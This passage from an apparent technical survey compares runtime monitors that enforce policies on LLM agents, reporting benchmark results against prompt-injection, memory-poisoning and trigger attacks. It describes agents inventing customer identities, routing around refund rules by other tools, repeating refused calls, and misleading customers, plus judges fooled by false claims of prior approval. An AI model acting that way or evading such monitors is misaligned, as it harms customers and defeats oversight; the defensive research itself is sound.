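
Checking actions with a language model is much slower. With PolicyGuard, the rival design that Yu and colleagues rebuilt, the average airline simulation took 74 per cent longer, even though the system made only 347 model judgements in 250 simulations, or about 1.4 per simulation. Some of the extra time may have come from longer conversations after refusals.

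How long a solver takes depends on the formula. Rule A does not need a solver at run time, because the monitor already has the values of *T* and *amount* and can do the comparison itself. If a shop uses a solver for each call, it should set a time limit and refuse the call if the solver has not finished by then.

Tether does more work than any of these because it runs the whole command under observation before deciding. Sistla and colleagues write that strace slowed their experiments considerably, but give no figure. They suggest replacing it with a faster tracing mechanism in the Linux kernel, such as eBPF. They also suggest writing the monitor in a faster language, such as Rust, and testing it against the Lean version. A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable for a coding agent that works alone for hours, but it would be annoying in a customer chat.

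### Commercial tools

Companies have begun to offer similar checks for their own and their customers' agents. Sistla and colleagues compare several of these products with Tether. They built a competing system and chose an example that suits it, so their comparison is more useful for learning what each product can observe than for ranking the products overall.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an Auto Mode in which a language model reviews commands before they run. On the same runs as Tether, Auto Mode stopped 91.6 per cent of attacks and interfered with 9.7 per cent of harmless runs. When Sistla and colleagues gave it the text of their policy, it stopped 89.2 per cent of attacks and interfered with only 3.5 per cent of harmless runs, fewer than Tether. It missed attacks hidden in scripts and sometimes gave different answers for the same run. The comparison excludes runs that Tether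 cannot trace, so it favours Tether.

NVIDIA's OpenShell limits which files and servers an agent can use. In the inventory example, it would allow both uploads because its rules cannot relate the uploaded report to the inventory. A Cedar policy that permits uploads of the report would also allow both, since Cedar evaluates each request separately.

Amazon Web Services introduced Dogwood in August 2026. It extends Cedar with conditions on earlier tool calls, within a window of at most 24 hours by default. A Dogwood rule can refuse the second upload if the history contains the copy from the inventory to the report. But it keeps no labels on files, so a route through one temporary file needs another rule, and a route through two files needs yet another. With *m* ways to copy a file and up to *k* copies in a row, the number of patterns is

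*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ.

With three ways to copy and up to four copies in a row, there are already 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns. A broader rule can forbid the agent from uploading anything it has written since reading the inventory, but that also blocks harmless files.

Dogwood also depends on what the host records. Strands Box, which Amazon Web Services introduced in October 2026, combines Dogwood with a shell that records which files each built-in command reads and writes. Other programs, such as the archiving tool `tar`, run in a separate sandbox that does not produce these records.

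The refund shop's two rules don't depend on where a file's contents came from, so the shop has little need for Tether's labels. A Cedar policy on the gateway would be enough if other software supplied the day's total, including reservations, and prevented two checks for the same customer from running at once.

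## Helping the agent continue after a refusal

Suppose a customer who has already received 60 euros today asks for another 60, and the monitor refuses the refund. The refusal is correct, but the outcome for the customer depends on what the language model does next. A good agent explains the daily limit and offers 40 euros today and 20 tomorrow, but many agents handle the refusal worse.

Some agents repeat the refused call. In Sankar and colleagues' tests of LEANGUARD, the monitor stopped 271 calls by Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, but these were attempts at only 141 different actions. Other agents give up and hand the customer to a member of staff. An agent may also look for another route, such as using a tool that Rule A does not cover to pay the 60 euros as a voucher. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled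 it, because the airline lets customers cancel business-class bookings. No monitor was running, but one that checks each call separately might have allowed both.

### What to do with the forbidden call

Miculicich and colleagues compared five ways for VeriGuard to respond to a violation. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash on Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated tasks in which an attacker tries to make the agent use a harmful tool.

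| Response | What the agent experiences | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the task | The whole task stops, with a notice about the violation | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | The step does not run, but the agent can continue | 38.1% | 0% |
| Halt one tool call | Only the forbidden call fails, and it returns nothing | 44.6% | 0% |
| Ask for a new plan | The agent learns which policy it violated, but nothing stops the call | 62.1% | 11.9% |
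| Halt the call and ask for a new plan | The call fails and the agent learns why | 63.3% | 0% |

The last row comes from Miculicich and colleagues' table. They report 63.6 per cent task success and 0.1 per cent attack success for the same combination in their text, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

Ending the task stops the attack but also lets an attacker disrupt the business, since one planted note could end a customer's conversation. One action can contain several calls, so halting only the refused call works better than blocking the whole action, because the harmless calls still run.

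The explanation mattered most for direct injections, where the attacker's instruction is part of the request. The agent completed 0.3 per cent of these tasks when VeriGuard only halted the call, and 50.5 per cent when VeriGuard also asked for a new plan. This increase accounts for about two thirds of the average gain from asking for a new plan. Without a reason for the missing result, the agent probably had little to prompt it to return to the original task.

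In this benchmark, the forbidden call usually serves the attacker, so the agent can drop it and still finish the user's task. The refund shop's monitor will often block something the customer asked for, which makes it harder for the agent to continue.

### Telling the agent which rule it broke

Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of explaining refusals to the agent on τ²-bench, which has no attacker. In one version of LEANGUARD, the agent learns only that the call did not run. In the other, it also receives the rules it broke, the evidence, and a plain-language hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange. The rules and evidence come from the Lean policy, but no proof covers the wording of the hint.

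With feedback, the number of refused calls fell from 983 to 719. Sankar and colleagues count an action as recovered if the agent later meets the missing requirement and the action goes through. Recovered actions rose from 34 of 620 (5.5 per cent) to 48 of 526 (9.1 per cent). Even with feedback, more than nine in ten refused actions never went through, though some of them never should have, because the policy forbids them whatever the agent does first.

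The effect on whole tasks is less certain. The five models completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without a monitor, 68.9 per cent with bare refusals and 70.9 per cent with feedback. The loss from bare refusals is statistically significant, but the two-point improvement from feedback is not. Four of the five models did better with feedback than with bare refusals, but the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 75.9 to 71.2 per cent. Feedback probably didn't cause this drop, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare refusals, it received no refusals when run with feedback.

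### Finding a permitted call automatically

With feedback alone, the language model has to correct the refused call itself. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a search program in Lean that looks for a similar call the policy would allow. In their example, an account has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes spending another 70. The program tries a finite list of edits and returns a call that spends 40, with a proof that the policy allows it.

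Developers have to define which edits preserve the user's intent. A customer who asked for 70 euros may accept 40 today, but someone buying a 70-euro ticket has no use for a payment of 40.

To test the program, Sankar and colleagues replayed the 1,613 calls that the policy had refused. Only 252 of these were refused because of an argument value, the kind of mistake that an edit can fix. The program found a provably permitted edit for 88 of them (35 per cent), typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, the edit sent a refund to the order's original payment method, as the refund shop's Rule B requires. Another 18 edits switched the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card.

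The agents never received these corrections, so the experiment doesn't show whether they help. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later found the same correction by itself. It completed the task in 16 of those 22 cases, but in only 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but the 22 tasks may have been easier. A repaired call must pass the normal check again, because the facts may have changed since the proof.

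Such a search can help with about one refusal in six. In the rest, the agent needs to complete an earlier step, get the customer's approval, use a different tool or make no call.

### Preventing the model from writing a forbidden call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes before the model has written a complete call that could be refused. A language model writes text one token (a short piece of a word or number) at a time, and the software that runs the model can restrict its choice at each step.

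Agent-C translates rules about the order of actions into a logical formula. While the model writes, an SMT solver checks whether the formula can still be true. If not, Agent-C goes back and has the model continue differently. Developers cannot control token choice in a closed model, so Agent-C waits for a complete tool call and requests another if it breaks a rule. Closed frontier models followed the rules 80.56 per cent of the time on average without a guardrail and 100 per cent with Agent-C.

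A call can follow the rules and still be wrong. Suppose an agent must look up an order before refunding it. It has looked up order 5127, the customer then asks about order 6001, and the model starts writing `refund(order=`. The only number it can now write is 5127, so the call would follow the rule but refund the wrong order. To prevent this, the software would have to go back to the choice of tool so that the model could look up order 6001 first.

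### Planning a permitted route in advance

Soteria, by He and colleagues at Princeton University and Snowflake, tries to avoid dead ends by having the agent write a plan and proving it before the first tool call. A monitor still checks every call because the agent may depart from the plan.

As with other formal policies, a language model drafts the tool contracts and specifications, and people review them. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. Soteria also needs a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. When a customer wants to cancel a booking and get a refund, the planner can combine two of these sub-plans without writing out every step again.

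A plan is a guarded transition system, which is a flowchart with exact conditions. Its states are stages of the procedure, its transitions perform tool calls, and a guard on a transition determines when the agent may take it. Here is He and colleagues' plan for cancelling a reservation, in simplified notation:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(rid)        -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours_since_booking(resv)    -> CHECK_RULES
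CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                       -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                          -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel_reservation(rid, reason)    -> DONE
```

The airline allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but only if the customer has not flown any part of the trip. The plan checks the time but not whether the customer has flown.

### How Dafny finds the missing step

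Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, the language Moon and Varshney used for their framework proof. At each state, Soteria collects the facts that tool results and earlier guards must have established by then. Dafny then checks three kinds of property.

For tool contracts, the known facts must imply the precondition of the next call. If *K* stands for those facts, *g* for the guard and *P* for the precondition, Dafny has to prove

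(*K* and *g*) → *P*.

Progress requires that some execution can reach each state and that at least one guard is true whenever the agent gets there. The example passes because the booking is either at most 24 hours old or more than 24 hours old. If the second guard were `hrs > 48`, an agent with a 30-hour-old booking would be stuck.

To check policy compliance, the Dafny version records each relevant call with its step number, arguments and result. The plan is correct only if, at every end state, each recorded cancellation comes after a flown-status check on the same reservation that returned "no flights flown". On the path to `DONE`, the record contains a cancellation but no such check, so Dafny rejects the plan and Soteria reports the failed specification to the planner.

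Besides adding the check between two existing states, the new plan needs a guard that leads to `NOT_PERMITTED` if the customer has already flown, because the formula also requires the check's result to be "no flights flown".

The planner gets up to eight further attempts. If none of them fully proves a plan, Soteria uses the best partly proved one and warns the agent about the unproved specifications. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully proved plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans and in 38 of 60 without them.

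### Using the plan after a refusal

During the task, the agent receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results rule out branches. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the cancellation branch disappears and only `NOT_PERMITTED` remains.

Suppose instead that the booking is recent and the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown segments. The monitor adds the proposed call to the history, finds that the extended history would break the specification, and refuses the call. The agent receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan. It can then check for flown segments and, if the customer has not flown, propose the cancellation again.

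The agent may depart from the plan as long as the monitor allows its calls. If the customer also asks about another reservation, the agent can look it up during the cancellation. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only calls from a fully proved plan, which would block the extra lookup.

Plans can also include required follow-up actions, which a monitor cannot enforce by refusing calls. For example, one rule from He and colleagues requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Dafny can prove that every successful path through the plan contains this step. But if the agent writes the file and then stops, the monitor can only report the missing step at the end of the task.

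### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs such as managing files and editing documents. They compared it with using no guardrail and with three other systems. NeMo Guardrails used a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked rules at run time without a plan.

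The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without violating any specification. Each cell lists the result for the best of the four alternatives, then the result for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
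| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

No run with Soteria violated a specification, whereas every alternative had violations in at least 7 per cent of runs. But He and colleagues counted violations using the same specifications that Soteria's monitor enforces, and they corrected and added specifications while auditing the results. The perfect score is therefore less surprising, and it doesn't show how well the specifications capture the airline's policy.

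The gains in completed tasks are more informative, but many have little to do with refusals. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 made the expected change in 57 per cent of the retail tasks that required one. With Soteria, it did so in all of them. In one task without the guardrail, it identified the customer, the order and the product over eleven tool calls, then transferred the customer to a human. The plan seems to have helped mainly by making it clearer to a hesitant agent when to act.

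He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, compliant task success was 44 per cent with an unproved plan, 46 with proofs, 50 with sub-plans as well, and 60 once the monitor was on. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 32, 32, 38 and 62. Adding proofs therefore gained one task out of 50 for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini 3 Flash. He and colleagues did not test the monitor with an unproved plan, so it is unclear how much the proofs contribute to the complete system.

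The main results also come from a single run per task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget of three planning retries, Soteria completed an average of 50.8 per cent of tasks and AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, completed 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria still avoided all violations, but its advantage in task completion for this model could be due to chance.

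On Toolathlon, some agents completed more tasks without Soteria than with it, if violations are ignored. With no guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent of tasks, but only 11.6 per cent without committing a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 per cent.

Planning also costs money, because Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. It raised the cost of an airline task from 3.1 to 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. On Toolathlon, where one plan covers the whole task, Soteria lowered the cost with Claude Opus 4.6 from 97 to 43 cents. Planning typically took between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, but could take up to 8.

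Soteria's proofs assume that tools satisfy their contracts. If a tool's result violates its contract at run time, Soteria aborts the task. Plans cannot contain loops, and Dafny may fail to verify a correct plan within the time limit.

### The disputed verifier tax

The figures from He and colleagues suggest that enforcement need not reduce task success. Dantas and colleagues, however, use the term "verifier tax", which implies that it does. They apply the term to the result of the customer-service study mentioned earlier, in which agents rarely completed tasks both safely and correctly.

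The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), does not show such a loss. It defines the tax as the extra conversation and computation that enforcement requires. The study ran 2,970 simulations on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Some agents called tools directly, while others had a planner and a verifier, with the same language model in every role. Adding these roles and giving the verifier the policy changed task success by −3.4 to +0.6 percentage points, depending on the model and domain.

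Agents that called tools directly completed at most 2.6 per cent of tasks both correctly and without a violation. With the policy verifier, the share was still at most 4.7 per cent, so the verifier did not cause the low figures. Token use was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high with the verifier, but part of that increase comes from the planner rather than from verification.

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail were invented identifiers. In one run, a customer did not want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, the agent changed the delivery address, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Invented identifiers appeared in 93.7 per cent of this model's retail runs, which is hard to reconcile with Sah and colleagues' claim that the verifier intercepted 94 per cent of forbidden calls. They also write that verifiers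 that only read text struggle to detect invented data, and they suggest that ordinary code should reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result.

Their design also accepts the agent's last proposal after three refusals in a row. This happened in only 28 runs, one of which succeeded, so it had little effect on the totals. These runs show that some agents repeat the same mistake even after repeated refusals.

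Reddy and colleagues report a clear gain from enforcement. They added four hand-written checks to GPT-4o mini and ran each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks five times. Task success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and the share of tasks solved in all five runs rose from 8 to 26 per cent. In a second set of 15 runs per task, success rose from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but they did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

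Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation check, the only check whose removal lowered success. Each refusal also included a reason, so the explanations may have contributed to the improvement.

### When to expect a gain or a loss

These results are compatible because enforcement affects task success only in runs where the monitor refuses something. Let *p* be the share of such runs, *q* the success rate they would have had without the monitor, and *r* their success rate with it. The overall change is then about

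*p* × (*r* − *q*).

In Reddy and colleagues' airline test, the checks refused calls in 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent, which accounts for 10 of the 12.4 percentage points gained overall. *q* was low because the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without an error, and the benchmark then finds the wrong data in the booking system. A run with a forbidden cancellation had usually failed already, so stopping the cancellation was more likely to help than harm.

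Sometimes the agent doesn't need to recover from a refusal. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the airline doesn't allow, and the correct outcome is to leave the booking alone. Agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without them succeeded at most once in 16.

In Sah and colleagues' test, by contrast, *q* was high compared with the agents' overall performance. An agent that invented a customer's identity could still make the expected change, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. Since almost all successful runs contained a violation, a verifier that caught every invented identifier would probably have reduced the success rate sharply, unless the agents had learned to ask for the real one. A business, though, should count only tasks completed within the rules, and by that measure a better verifier could have lowered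 the success rate only slightly.

Even compliant success can fall when the monitor refuses permitted calls or leaves the agent no permitted way to complete the task. On DTap, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change it. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, although it stayed at about 75 per cent in telecom, where such tasks rarely require a change. No refusal message could have helped the agents in other domains, because they could not obtain the missing permission.

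Checks also help little where tools already enforce the rules. Reddy and colleagues added checks to eight retail tasks whose tools reject most forbidden changes. Success went from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, and it partly reflects a faulty check.

The refund shop is more like the airline than like this retail system. Its refund tool carries out any well-formed request, its records contain the information needed to check both rules, and many requests should be refused. Checks on refunds should therefore prevent few tasks from being completed and may prevent some failures. A planner like Soteria's is probably not worth adding for two rules. The monitor can return a message such as "40 euros left today, original card only", and the agent can offer the customer that amount.

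## What the experiments show

Evaluations use several measures, since any one alone can make a system look better than it is. For example, a monitor that refuses every call would stop every attack, but it would also block every legitimate call.

### How to read an evaluation

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal | It is also low if the agent ignores the attacks by itself |
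| Violation rate | Executed changes that break the policy, as a share of all executed changes | It misses violations of any rule that the scorer lacks |
| Task success without attacks | Legitimate tasks completed when nobody interferes | It can include tasks completed by breaking the policy |
| Task success under attack | Legitimate tasks completed while an attacker interferes | An agent can finish the task and carry out the attack as well |
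| Safe completion | Tasks completed correctly and without a violation | It depends on the scorer's list of rules |
| False refusals | Permitted calls that the monitor blocks | The count depends on how one reads ambiguous clauses |

Dantas and colleagues call safe completion the "safe success rate" and treat it as the main measure of whether enforcement works.

An attack success rate of zero is little evidence that a monitor works unless the number of attempts is also reported, because the agent may never have tried to carry out the attack. When Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of 288 attacked runs, and the success rate was zero because the monitor refused the call every time.

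A benchmark can also overcount or undercount successful attacks. In the workplace-chat tasks, AgentDojo counted 11 successful attacks on a monitored Llama agent, although the monitor had refused every malicious call. For that attack, the benchmark scores the calls the agent proposes, whether or not they run. In the banking tasks, it counted no successful attacks on the same model, but in 11 of 140 runs the attacker asked for money and the agent sent it to someone the account holder already knew. In total, $41,250 left the account, though none of it went to the attacker.

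False refusals are just as hard to count. Yu and colleagues showed a language model 109 calls that NOMOS would have refused in otherwise successful runs, and the model classified 57 of them as permitted. In 48 of those 57, the dispute was whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes. If it does, about half of the 109 refusals were mistakes, but if it doesn't, Yu and colleagues found only four mistakes.

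### Who keeps the score

LEANGUARD never executed a call that its own policy forbids, which Sankar and colleagues say is true "by construction" because the monitor lets through only calls that the policy allows. They used the same policy to score two rival systems on τ²-bench. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.0 per cent of runs without a guard, 1.6 per cent with ToolSafe (a trained model that checks each call), 2.6 per cent with Progent and 0.0 per cent with LEANGUARD. These figures confirm that nothing got past LEANGUARD's monitor in these runs, but they are a poor way to rank the systems because only LEANGUARD was enforcing the rules used for scoring.

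The results were less favourable when Sankar and colleagues used a language model, one of the five under test, to check runs against the full written policy. It flagged violations in 9.7 per cent of runs without a guard and 6.5 per cent of runs with LEANGUARD and feedback. Some of the remaining flags were mistakes, such as 18 flags on roaming activations for customers who were in fact abroad. Others concerned written rules that nobody had formalised, such as when to transfer a customer to a human.

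Yu and colleagues scored NOMOS with a separate set of hand-written rules. This is a better method, but the result still depends on which rules the set contains. An audit of the retail domain found three violations that the scorer had missed, so the researchers added two rules and recalculated. The violation rate with the monitor rose from 3.3 to 6.9 per cent, although neither the agent nor the monitor had changed.

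### VeriGuard against a plain guardrail

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench with four models. Some attacks put instructions in the user's request, a tool result or the agent's stored memory. Others used a hidden trigger to change the agent's plan. The most useful comparison is with a plain guardrail, a language model that receives the same information as VeriGuard and judges whether an action complies without generating or proving code.

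Both defences reduced attack success to 0 per cent with every model. They differed in how many legitimate tasks the agent still completed:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Task success, no defence | Task success, guardrail | Task success, VeriGuard | Task success, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 63.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% | 76.5% |
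| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.4% | 85.1% | 99.8% |

The guardrail column shows the guardrail's mean result across the four kinds of attack. Miculicich and colleagues report lower averages for two models, 40.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 44.6 per cent for GPT-4.1, but these don't match the individual results in their table.

VeriGuard's measured advantage is therefore 8 to 17 percentage points in task success, with no advantage in attack success. Miculicich and colleagues conclude that strong models can already detect violations in this benchmark, and that the difficulty is stopping only the harmful part of what the agent does.

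But VeriGuard's lead may come more from how it responds to a violation than from how it detects one. VeriGuard stopped the forbidden call and asked the agent for a new plan. The description of the guardrail explains how it judges an action, but not what happens after it finds a violation. In the earlier comparison of responses, when VeriGuard stopped the call without asking for a new plan, it completed only 44.6 per cent of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, slightly less than the guardrail. If the guardrail merely blocked actions, asking for a new plan could explain nearly all of VeriGuard's lead. A fair test would have both systems respond to violations in the same way.

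With Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard also exceeded the no-attack score, which Miculicich and colleagues treat as an upper limit. Asking the agent for a new plan may help it with the task itself, or the scores may vary by a few points from run to run. The table gives no margins of error.

The guardrail's zero doesn't show that a language model is a safe judge either, because the benchmark's attacks target only the agent. An attacker who knows about the guardrail would target it too. In Ray's tests, a short false claim of prior approval sharply raised most judges' miss rates. VeriGuard is partly exposed to the same problem because it uses a language model to fill in the policy's arguments.

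### Two tests of access control

The other two benchmarks have no attacker. In EICU-AC, an agent answers questions about patient databases and must refuse if the user's role doesn't permit access to the data. Mind2Web-SC has rules that bar certain users from certain activities on the web. Each case has a correct answer, "allow" or "deny", so the results can be reported as precision (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall (the share of forbidden requests that were refused).

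VeriGuard classified every EICU-AC case correctly with all three models tested. The improvement is small because GuardAgent, which uses a language model to write code that checks the agent's actions, had already reached 98.7 per cent accuracy.

On Mind2Web-SC, VeriGuard did slightly worse than AGrail, a system that keeps a memory of earlier safety checks. Both used GPT-4o:

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
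|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent (GPT-4) | 90.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| AGrail (GPT-4o) | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| VeriGuard (GPT-4o) | 95.1% | 91.3% | 99.0% |

About 9% of VeriGuard's refusals were false, compared with 1% of AGrail's. Miculicich and colleagues reasonably argue that recall matters more for security, but the difference in recall is only one percentage point. On Mind2Web-SC, VeriGuard blocked every violation only with GPT-4.1, although they write that it does so on both benchmarks. The figures for the rival systems come from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap.

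### What formal verification added to VeriGuard

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench with Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding its stages one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Generating a policy reduced the average attack success rate from 53.5 to 9.97 per cent, and the next two stages brought it to zero. Formal verification was added last, so the experiment could not show any further reduction from it.

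The paper calls both middle stages "validation". The second was probably testing, since VeriGuard runs its validator before its tests. If so, a generated policy that had passed its tests was already enough for a perfect security score.

Some of the ablation's other figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. Its starting rate is 53.5 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent in the main results. For memory poisoning, attack success in the ablation is 31.75 per cent after policy generation, but in the main results it is only 15 per cent for an agent with no defence at all. The order in which attacks disappeared is still clear, but we can't tell exactly how much each stage contributed.

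Task success rose from 51.87 to 63.25 per cent over the whole sequence, so the proof may have improved some policies. It would be more informative to know how many policies Nagini rejected after they passed their tests, and what was wrong with them.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might write better first drafts or resist more attacks without help. No independent replication seems to have appeared, and one would be difficult because VeriGuard's code has not been released, according to Yu and colleagues. Limited replication is a common problem in the field. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies.

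### NOMOS in customer service

Yu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 26B, an open model, on τ²-bench with and without NOMOS. The separate hand-written rules gave these violation rates:

| Domain | Without monitor | With NOMOS | With NOMOS, if one "yes" covers several changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 changes (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 2.6%, down from 36.8% |
| Retail | 188 of 611 changes (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 5.3%, down from 13.6% |

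The reduction is large under either reading of the confirmation clause. In retail, the agent made almost as many changes as before, so inactivity alone doesn't explain the reduction. The monitored airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed more tasks. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent, which could be due to chance. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 23.0 to 37.0 per cent, which is statistically significant. Retail success hardly changed.

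Safe completion rose from 32.4 to 47.6 per cent in the airline domain and from 41.0 to 47.8 per cent in retail. The retail gain nearly disappears if one "yes" counts as approval for several changes.

A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, used the same airline rules without recompilation. With monitoring, its violation rate fell from 86.9 to 7.1 per cent and its task success rose from 22.8 to 46.8 per cent. The monitored agent made only 28 changes to the booking system in 250 runs. Since 117 of those runs succeeded, at least 89 succeeded without any change. Evidently, an agent can complete many of the airline tasks correctly by leaving the data alone. A shop that should grant most of its refund requests should not expect the same improvement.

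### NOMOS under attack

AgentDojo supplies attacks but no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Attack success, without → with NOMOS | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, files and calendar) | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
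| Workplace chat | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Writing a policy with knowledge of the attacks could make the defence look more effective than it is. Yu and colleagues respond that three banking rules covered nine different attack goals, and that the airline and retail policies came from the benchmark. They concede that this argument is weaker for the other three groups, where several clauses name what the attacks target. They also revised the banking policy after seeing which ordinary tasks it blocked, so it may block a larger share of ordinary tasks in a new set.

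How much legitimate work the rule blocks depends on where the agent finds the target of an action. A banking customer usually names the recipient or has paid them before. In workplace chat, a user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted, and the agent has to find the link in a message. An attacker's link also arrives in a message. The rule allows only targets that the user has named, so it blocks both links. The refund shop is closer to banking because the original payment method is already on record.

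### NOMOS and Progent

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent and three of AgentDojo's own defences on the banking tasks, with the same agent model and attacks. Three of these four rivals are informative:

| Defence | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Choosing the tools for each task in advance | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
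| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

NOMOS did better than Progent on all three measures, although the gap without attacks could be due to chance because there were only 16 tasks. The attacks that got past Progent were the ones on vague requests described earlier.

The test put Progent at a disadvantage. Its public code contains no hand-written policies, so Yu and colleagues could run only the version in which a language model writes a policy for each task. They used Gemma 4 26B, which may write worse policies than a frontier model. Progent's developers report that 1.0 per cent of attacks succeeded with generated policies, which also lowered task success by three points, and that no attacks succeeded with hand-written ones. The comparison is good evidence that a standing policy document helps when requests are vague, but it doesn't show which system is better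 when each has a good policy.

### LEANGUARD with permission only to read

Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on DTap with five Qwen models. Attacks in the user's request succeeded in 57.9 per cent of runs without a guard and in 5.9 per cent with LEANGUARD. For attacks hidden in tool results, the rate fell from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent.

The price of this read-only policy was the drop in completed ordinary tasks mentioned earlier, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The results for individual domains show how closely protection and lost work are connected:

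| Domain | Direct attack success, without → with LEANGUARD | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 55.1% → 2.4% | 75.1% → 75.3% |
| Customer service | 72.4% → 7.2% | 71.1% → 29.0% |
| Travel | 64.3% → 0.0% | 66.6% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 35.6% → 0.0% | 86.7% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 53.8% → 14.2% | 45.9% → 0.3% |

In travel and finance, LEANGUARD blocked every direct attack but also kept the agent from completing any ordinary task, as a monitor that refused all calls would have done. It gave strong protection without blocking ordinary tasks only in telecom, where the agent seldom has to change data.

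A fault in the medical domain also contributed to the overall loss. Of the 1,918 ordinary cases that agents solved only without the guard, 992 were medical cases in which LEANGUARD had refused to register the patient. In the other domains, the guard reduced ordinary task success from 60.2 to 24.3 per cent. Most of these remaining losses occurred because nobody had given the agent permission to make a booking, place a trade or send an email. The experiment therefore tests one very strict policy and provides little evidence of how much LEANGUARD would reduce task success with sensible permissions.

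About 10 per cent of the runs without a guard and 14 per cent of those with LEANGUARD received no score, often because the conversation had become too long for the model. Sankar and colleagues exclude these runs from the percentages, which adds some uncertainty.

### Attacks that need no tool call

In 289 runs, an attack succeeded even though LEANGUARD was active. LEANGUARD allowed no call that changed data in any of these runs, and in 158 of them it allowed no calls at all. The harm was in the agents' text, which misreported the amount of a bill, invented company policies, or asked customers for passport and card details under a pretext.

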